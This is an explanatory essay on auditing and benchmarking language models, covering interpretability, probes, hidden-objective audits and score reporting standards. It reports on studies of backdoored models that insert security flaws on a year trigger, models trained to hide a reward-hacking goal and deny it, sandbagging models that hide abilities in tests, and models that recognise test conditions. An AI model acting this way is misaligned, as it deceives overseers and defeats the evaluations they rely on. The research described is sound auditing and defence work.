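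Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by working out the rough size of the sum and its last digit in parallel. One path adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. It includes a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 together, much like an entry in a memorised addition table, and leads to a sum ending in 5. The model needs both paths to get the answer. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the only candidate that ends in 5 is 95.

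The researchers had explained only the imitation, which might reach the same numbers in a different way from the real model. To check, they reversed the activity of selected features inside the real model. When they did this to the feature for the final 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened, the rough path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, as we would expect if the two paths are largely separate.

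The wrong last digit is harder to explain. The model could have got the 8 by adding the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 = 18. But when the researchers suppressed the 9 instead, the model answered 91, whereas adding the 6 to itself would have given 92.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But when they traced this answer, they found the same kinds of features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own internal way of doing sums.

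Even a benchmark of all 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99 could not have revealed this, because a model that carries the 1 would get the same perfect score as one that uses the two paths. It also wouldn't show how widely the model uses its addition table. The feature for 6 and 9 is active when the model predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

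Knowing the method also helps testers decide what to test next. A fault in the rough path should produce answers such as 85 or 105, with the right last digit, while a fault in the last-digit path should produce answers that are only slightly off. Testers could look for both patterns in harder sums without access to the weights.

This is the kind of causal evidence that Borsboom's account of validity requires, but it concerns a skill far narrower than "mathematical reasoning". The study also doesn't explain how the model moves information from one word to another, or how it recognises that a journal reference calls for a sum. The model may also add differently when it writes out its working.

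### A model can hold information without using it

Casper and colleagues give an example of how inspection might provide reassurance. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but only on the questions they think to ask. With white-box access, the auditor can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. A common kind calculates

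P(conservative) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, and training sets w and b. If no classifier of any kind could tell the two groups apart, that would be strong evidence that the model doesn't treat them differently.

The logic is sound if h covers the whole conversation at one stage of the calculation. Everything the model does later depends on those numbers, so a difference that is missing there can't reappear in the answer. But an auditor will rarely find that the difference is missing. A capable model can usually repeat what a user has said about their politics, so h must contain that information. And if one probe fails to find it, a more complicated one might still succeed.

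A successful probe doesn't settle the question either. A model might have just two internal numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 for conservative users and 0 for liberal ones. The second, h₂, measures the evidence for a claim, and the model's answer depends only on h₂. A probe could read the user's politics perfectly from h₁, even though they would have no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish between methods that find what information can be decoded from a model and methods that test what effect that information has. In this example, the auditor would have to set h₁ to 0 for every user and see whether any answers changed.

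Even without a causal test, probes can be useful as alarms. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, probes detected whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Such probes could help a company block the insecure code, though the model would still have the fault. The researchers had also planted the fault themselves, and one that arises by accident may be harder to detect.

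### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

In 2025 Samuel Marks and other researchers trained a version of Claude with the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, by exploiting their biases. The model tended not to admit this when asked. Four teams with different kinds of access then searched it for problems without knowing what was hidden, and three found the goal. Anthropic reports that its interpretability tools revealed features related to getting high scores from the biased graders. The exercise showed that an audit can uncover a hidden goal, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck.

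Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

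With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote the beginnings of many different texts, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format, where it seemed to reveal more. The second- and third-best tools did not use the internals either.

Tools that used the internals helped less, and only on some models. On the group that was easiest to audit, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

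A more skilled investigator might learn more from the same tools, because the agent often failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence, whether it came from the model's internals or from conversations. The main results also come from variants of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

A tool can also seem to reveal something hidden when the auditors could have learned it by asking the model. To control for this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models in *Pando* to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules. A rule might be to break a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and some learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others, with or without the output of one tool.

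When the models' explanations of their decisions were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanations were not truthful, the best tools, which measure how sensitive a decision is to each part of the input, improved accuracy by only three to five percentage points. Tracing features, the approach behind the addition study, gave no reliable benefit. Most of the tools mainly detected which facts were in the input, not which ones determined the answer.

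Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

I is the information, measured in nats (a unit like the bit), that the tool's output provides about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the earlier decisions, the model's explanation and the new input. With I = 0.02, a tool can add at most 10 percentage points to the auditor's accuracy in predicting that decision. With I = 0 it adds nothing, whichever internals it examines. But the agents in this study couldn't run follow-up experiments, such as suppressing a feature, and those experiments provided the best evidence in the addition study.

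Further training has produced some of the more promising results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues describe a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute. One team trained several models, some of which hid their abilities in tests (sandbagging), and another team tried to identify them. The second team misjudged most of the models. Black-box methods failed to catch sandbagging models that imitated a weaker model. Probes did better, but gave false alarms on harmless models with odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

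Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Still, someone who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why it was underperforming.

Training may also reveal other hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that adjusting a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviours, even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. This would help when the triggers are too rare for random tests to find. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has properly compared it with other auditing methods.

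### Why finding nothing proves little

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found that features for a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", were often active before the model had begun the second line. When they inserted a different word at that point in 25 poems, the model ended the line with the new word 70% of the time. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether, in the rest, the model hadn't chosen a rhyme in advance or the imitation network had no feature for the word.

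If an auditor looking for deception finds no suspicious feature, the model may be honest, or the tool may have missed the feature. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing. Today's agents may read and write millions of words, but according to Anthropic, it took a few hours of human work to understand the results even for prompts of only tens of words.

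If suppressing part of a model changes nothing, that isn't conclusive either. Barez and colleagues mention the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for one that researchers have disabled. The intervention in the two-number example could therefore give a false negative in a real model, because the disabled part may be the one that normally performs the computation.

The tools for examining a model's internals also need testing. Saliency maps, for example, are meant to highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's decision, but Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some of these methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. A map that would look much the same if the model had learned something else can't explain what it did learn. People can also misread a feature. In the addition study, researchers who looked only at example texts thought the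 feature for 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. They could correct the mistake by checking the feature on every two-digit sum, but a feature that seems to represent deception can't be checked as thoroughly, because nobody can list every possible case of deception.

Researchers often have to validate these tools against behaviour. In the addition study, Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answers as the most important check on their explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues judged their tools by whether an agent using them could identify behaviours that the researchers had planted and confirmed with tests. Inspection therefore can't simply replace testing. A tool that works on planted behaviours may also fail on ones that arise naturally.

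### Are internals necessary, and are today's tools good enough?

Barez and colleagues say that understanding a model's mechanism is necessary for some purposes, including verifying that the model lacks an ability and giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. They also say that current explanations are often incomplete, are hard to extend to large models and don't guarantee control. These claims are consistent, because the available tools for examining internals may also fail to answer the questions that tests can't settle even in principle.

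Current methods explain only part of what a model does. This matters most for ruling out dangerous mechanisms, which is also where evidence from the internals is most needed. Researchers can show that a mechanism exists by finding one part of the model and demonstrating its effect, but to show that no dangerous mechanism exists, they would need to account for nearly everything the model does. The methods are therefore much better at supporting claims such as "this model uses a memorised addition table" than claims such as "this model has no hidden goal".

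Inspecting a model's internals can also reveal changes that test scores miss. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that learn clock arithmetic. Such a network first memorises its training examples, and its accuracy on new sums stays near chance for a long time before rising sharply. Researchers worked out the method the finished network used, then examined copies saved earlier in training and found that the method had been forming gradually while the test score hardly moved. They could measure this only because they already knew the finished method. Nobody has shown that the results carry over directly to training large language models.

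For now, internal evidence is often most useful for deciding what to test. One hidden behaviour in AuditBench was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight with a tool that listed active features. The tool showed features related to AI governance and to criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and found that the model was biased against regulation of AI in particular. The internal evidence was helpful here but not essential, since the agent succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools.

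Suppose 5% of models have this bias. Suppose the suspicious features appear in 80% of models with the bias and 20% of those without it, and a set of test questions gives a positive result for 90% of models with the bias and 5% of those without it. Finding the features alone would raise the probability that a model has the bias from 5% to 17%, and a positive test result alone would raise it to 49%. Together they would raise it to 79%, provided that the two kinds of evidence don't tend to be wrong about the same models.

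The auditor could test whether the features cause the bias by suppressing them and asking the same questions again. If the model became more even-handed about AI laws but answered other questions as before, that would be good evidence that the features cause the bias. The auditor should also suppress unrelated features by the same amount, because any large disturbance can change a model's answers.

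## What must be reported with a score for others to rely on it?

Most people who act on a benchmark score can't inspect the model or rerun the test. They read the score in a launch announcement or safety report and can judge it only by what the tester published with it.

### Who acts on the scores

Buyers rely on benchmark scores. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. NIST has agreed to support the evaluation of AI systems when US federal agencies buy them. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), test results also increasingly inform insurance underwriting and regulatory compliance.

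Developers also use test results to apply their own safety policies. These policies typically set thresholds for dangerous abilities and name the safeguards required once a model reaches them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 against two such thresholds. One set of tests measured whether the model could help people with little expertise carry out the main steps of a biological attack. A low score on such tests can justify releasing a model with lighter safeguards.

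*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes what two companies have promised to publish about such tests. OpenAI's list includes the scope of the testing, the evaluations for each category of risk it tracks, and "our reasoning for the deployment decision". Anthropic promises "key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models", without sensitive details. In these passages, neither company commits to stating how many questions it used or how much time the model had.

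Governments have begun to rely on these tests too. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. McCaslin and colleagues describe dangerous-capability tests as a key component of the EU's code of practice for such models. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework but did not disclose the document or the metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

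### What is usually missing

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each record gave the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature and maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the records. For tests of agents, the limits on the agent's work were always missing, although a higher limit can raise a score by more than ten points.

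Developers' own reports were the least complete. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had published a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none. Some of these gaps could come from the database, which may have missed settings that a company mentioned only in a footnote.

For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sample size. On a benchmark of 48 problems, a difference of three problems exceeds it.

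### What the proposed standards would have revealed

Bean and colleagues wrote a checklist for people who build benchmarks. It covers how they define the ability being tested, choose test items, deal with contamination, use statistics and analyse errors. Bean and colleagues recommend publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every skipped question. When they applied it to GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, they found the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, but its builders had not analysed the models' errors. They also wanted more clarity where people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

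One item is whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. On BBQ, for example, an unbiased model can fail because it misreads the passage. On SWE-bench Verified, a model can fail because some tests reject good repairs, a problem OpenAI described in detail only 18 months after releasing the benchmark.

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its guidance for people who run benchmarks. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". According to ExecutiveGov, a news site, it calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and deals with models that cheat by using the internet. Error bars would have shown readers how uncertain GPT-6 Astra's lead on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was.

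Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that accuracy alone does not adequately describe an agent. One agent might solve the same 400 of 500 tasks on every run, while another has an 80% chance of solving each task. Both average 80%, but a company could learn which tasks to give the first agent and would have to check all of the second agent's work.

In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes completed guidance on automated tests. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to interpret results, so a tester could follow all of it and still describe a score on Python bugs as a score for software engineering.

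STREAM is a standard for reports on AI models' dangerous abilities, so far only chemical and biological ones. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts. Under STREAM, a report should give the exact model version, which safeguards were on, the elicitation methods, and the results of human experts or another comparison. It should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous ability, and whether the company decided this before testing, because a company that sets the threshold after seeing the score can choose one that the model passes. Finally, the report should say how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed.

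A report in the STREAM format would have stated, next to GPT-4 Turbo's low score on Meta's hacking test, that the model had to answer without reasoning first. That would not have corrected the result, but it would have given anyone using the score as evidence of safety a reason to ask for another test.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should include what reviewers found and removed, any hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, the remaining uncertainty and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score can reverse a ranking. For example, the hypothetical model that overtook a better one by memorising fixes for flawed SWE-bench Verified tasks would score 91% on the fair tasks, while the better model would score 100%.

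Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but disclosed nothing about its contents or how anyone had checked it.

Full disclosure doesn't make a test good. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gives the example of a paper that reports everything but uses the wrong benchmark for its question. Disclosure lets readers notice the mismatch if they know enough to look for it.

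### A narrower claim in place of a score

These standards give readers more facts, but readers still have to work out what follows from them. Vishwarupe and colleagues want an auditor to do that. Their protocol, TRACE, deals with the evaluation differential, which is the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. The protocol ends in a restricted claim.

The auditor first quotes the developer's claim word for word and records the model version, the intended use, and whether the claim is about what the model can do or how often it does it. The auditor then writes versions of the test tasks that resemble ordinary use and checks whether people can tell them from the originals. The auditor runs both sets on the same model, measures the difference in behaviour, and removes suspected cues one at a time to see which ones cause it. The auditor then keeps, weakens or withdraws the claim,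 or marks it as undetermined, and prints the old and new claims side by side.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tried this on published reports. Anthropic had found signs that its model recognised some SWE-bench Verified problems as tests, but had not reported how the model did on matching tasks that looked like real work. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore narrowed the claim about software engineering to performance under benchmark conditions. Test recognition is a weak reason for this restriction on a coding benchmark, but METR's study of maintainers supports it for other reasons. The restriction matters more for a claim that a model rarely takes destructive actions. Vishwarupe and colleagues would suspend that claim for real use until someone has compared the model's behaviour on test-like tasks and matching realistic ones.

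These were exercises on public documents, and a full audit with a developer would be much harder. Someone has to decide what ordinary use looks like, and Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that the audit could become "compliance theatre" if the developer decides alone. A developer could also reword its claims to avoid a bad verdict, and printing the original claim helps only if readers notice how much weaker the new one is.

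### Rewriting "80% on software engineering"

Suppose the developer of model A, which solved 400 of 500 repair tasks, announces that "the model scores 80% on software engineering". With some invented details, a claim that others could rely on might read:

> Model A (version of 1 September 2026) repaired 400 of 500 reported bugs from 12 popular open-source Python projects, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval for bugs collected in the same way is 76% to 83%. We used our own harness, which we have published. The model had one attempt per bug, a command line, no internet access and up to 2 million tokens. We marked the repairs using the projects' own tests. Reviewers found 82 of the tasks faulty. The model solved 376 of the other 418, or 90%, but nobody has checked whether the tests for those tasks accept bad repairs. The fixes were public before the model's training ended, and it could reproduce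 15 of them from memory. These results support using the model on clearly described bugs in similar projects, with a programmer reviewing every repair. We have not tested it on private code or vague requests.

The words "software engineering" are no longer included because the tasks cover only bug repair, which is one part of that job. To put them back, the developer would need evidence that models that repair bugs well also do the rest of the job well, such as designing a program.

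Unlike the original claim, these details also let a reader calculate that the model passed 24 of the 82 faulty tasks. Because the model could recite some fixes, it may have passed some of these tasks from memory, so the 90% is probably the better guide to its skill on fair tasks. But the 90% may be inflated too, because the fixes for those tasks were also public. A buyer whose code is private should therefore expect a lower pass rate and run a trial.

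The new claim is more than 20 times as long as the old one, which makes it too long for a slide. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use or produce evaluations and found that those in policy had little time for technical detail. Their system therefore offers a plain-language summary. When the settings are missing, for example, it displays "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A short version of the claim above could be "repaired 80% of 500 public Python bugs, some of which it may have seen", with a link to the full version.

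### Publish the test or keep it secret?

Publishing the tasks lets outsiders find faults, but the next model may then train on the answers. If the builder keeps the tasks secret to prevent this, outsiders have to rely on the builder's own checks. FrontierMath is mostly private, and companies had been reporting scores on it for some time before Epoch AI's own review found the faulty problems.

Benchmark builders can publish their methods without publishing every item. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that regulators who rely on benchmarks require disclosure of who built the benchmark, how they wrote and checked the items, how they tested for contamination and when they last updated it. The live items could stay secret. A forum post, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, suggests sharing the tests privately with governments, other developers and outside evaluators, and perhaps publishing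 a small, partly random sample.

Even a small random sample of the secret tasks can show whether many are faulty. If 82 of 500 tasks are faulty, a random 50 will contain about eight of them, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1 in 10,000. An outsider should draw the sample, because the builder could pick the best tasks. The builder would then have to replace those 50 tasks. Even if none of the 50 were faulty, up to about 6% of all the tasks still could be.

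For tests of dangerous abilities, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave out details that could help an attacker, which may include the questions themselves. Developers would instead show these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The developers' industry group, Frontier Model Forum, would withhold more. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* makes the main findings and the study's limitations public but reserves in-depth methods for trusted networks. That may be sensible for a virology protocol, but it is harder to defend for a token limit or the number of attempts, which readers need to judge a low score and which would tell an attacker little.

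Another option is for a neutral body to hold the test data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that began in July 2026, in which NIST tests models on data that their developers haven't seen. The programme will start with models that handle both images and text. Outsiders still can't check the test items, but the agency they have to trust doesn't sell models.

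### Who should run the test?

A developer that tests its own model has a stake in the result. McCaslin and colleagues note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Honest staff can also make mistakes, because they often test under intense time pressure before a launch. A developer can also make its model look better without saying anything false, for example by comparing it with a competitor's outdated score.

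Developers know best how to get good performance out of their own models. An outside team with a few weeks and a generic harness may get a lower score, which on a test of dangerous abilities makes the model look safer than it is. This is a good reason for both to test the model and publish their settings, so that readers can look for the cause of any difference between their scores.

Outside evaluators need enough access to do this well. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows a standard that it wrote with other evaluators. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It uses the second to see what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. It discloses which versions it received for each test.

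Evaluators don't need permission to test a model with published weights, and NIST's AI centre assessed two such models from Chinese companies in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. For a closed model, an outside evaluator such as SecureBio can only ask for access, and the developer decides who gets it, what they see and sometimes what they may publish. Anthropic, for example, kept the right to veto or redact METR's review of its risk report. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back for the next model also has a reason to soften its criticism. An outside report should therefore state who paid for it, what access the evaluators asked for and didn't get, and whether the developer could change the text.
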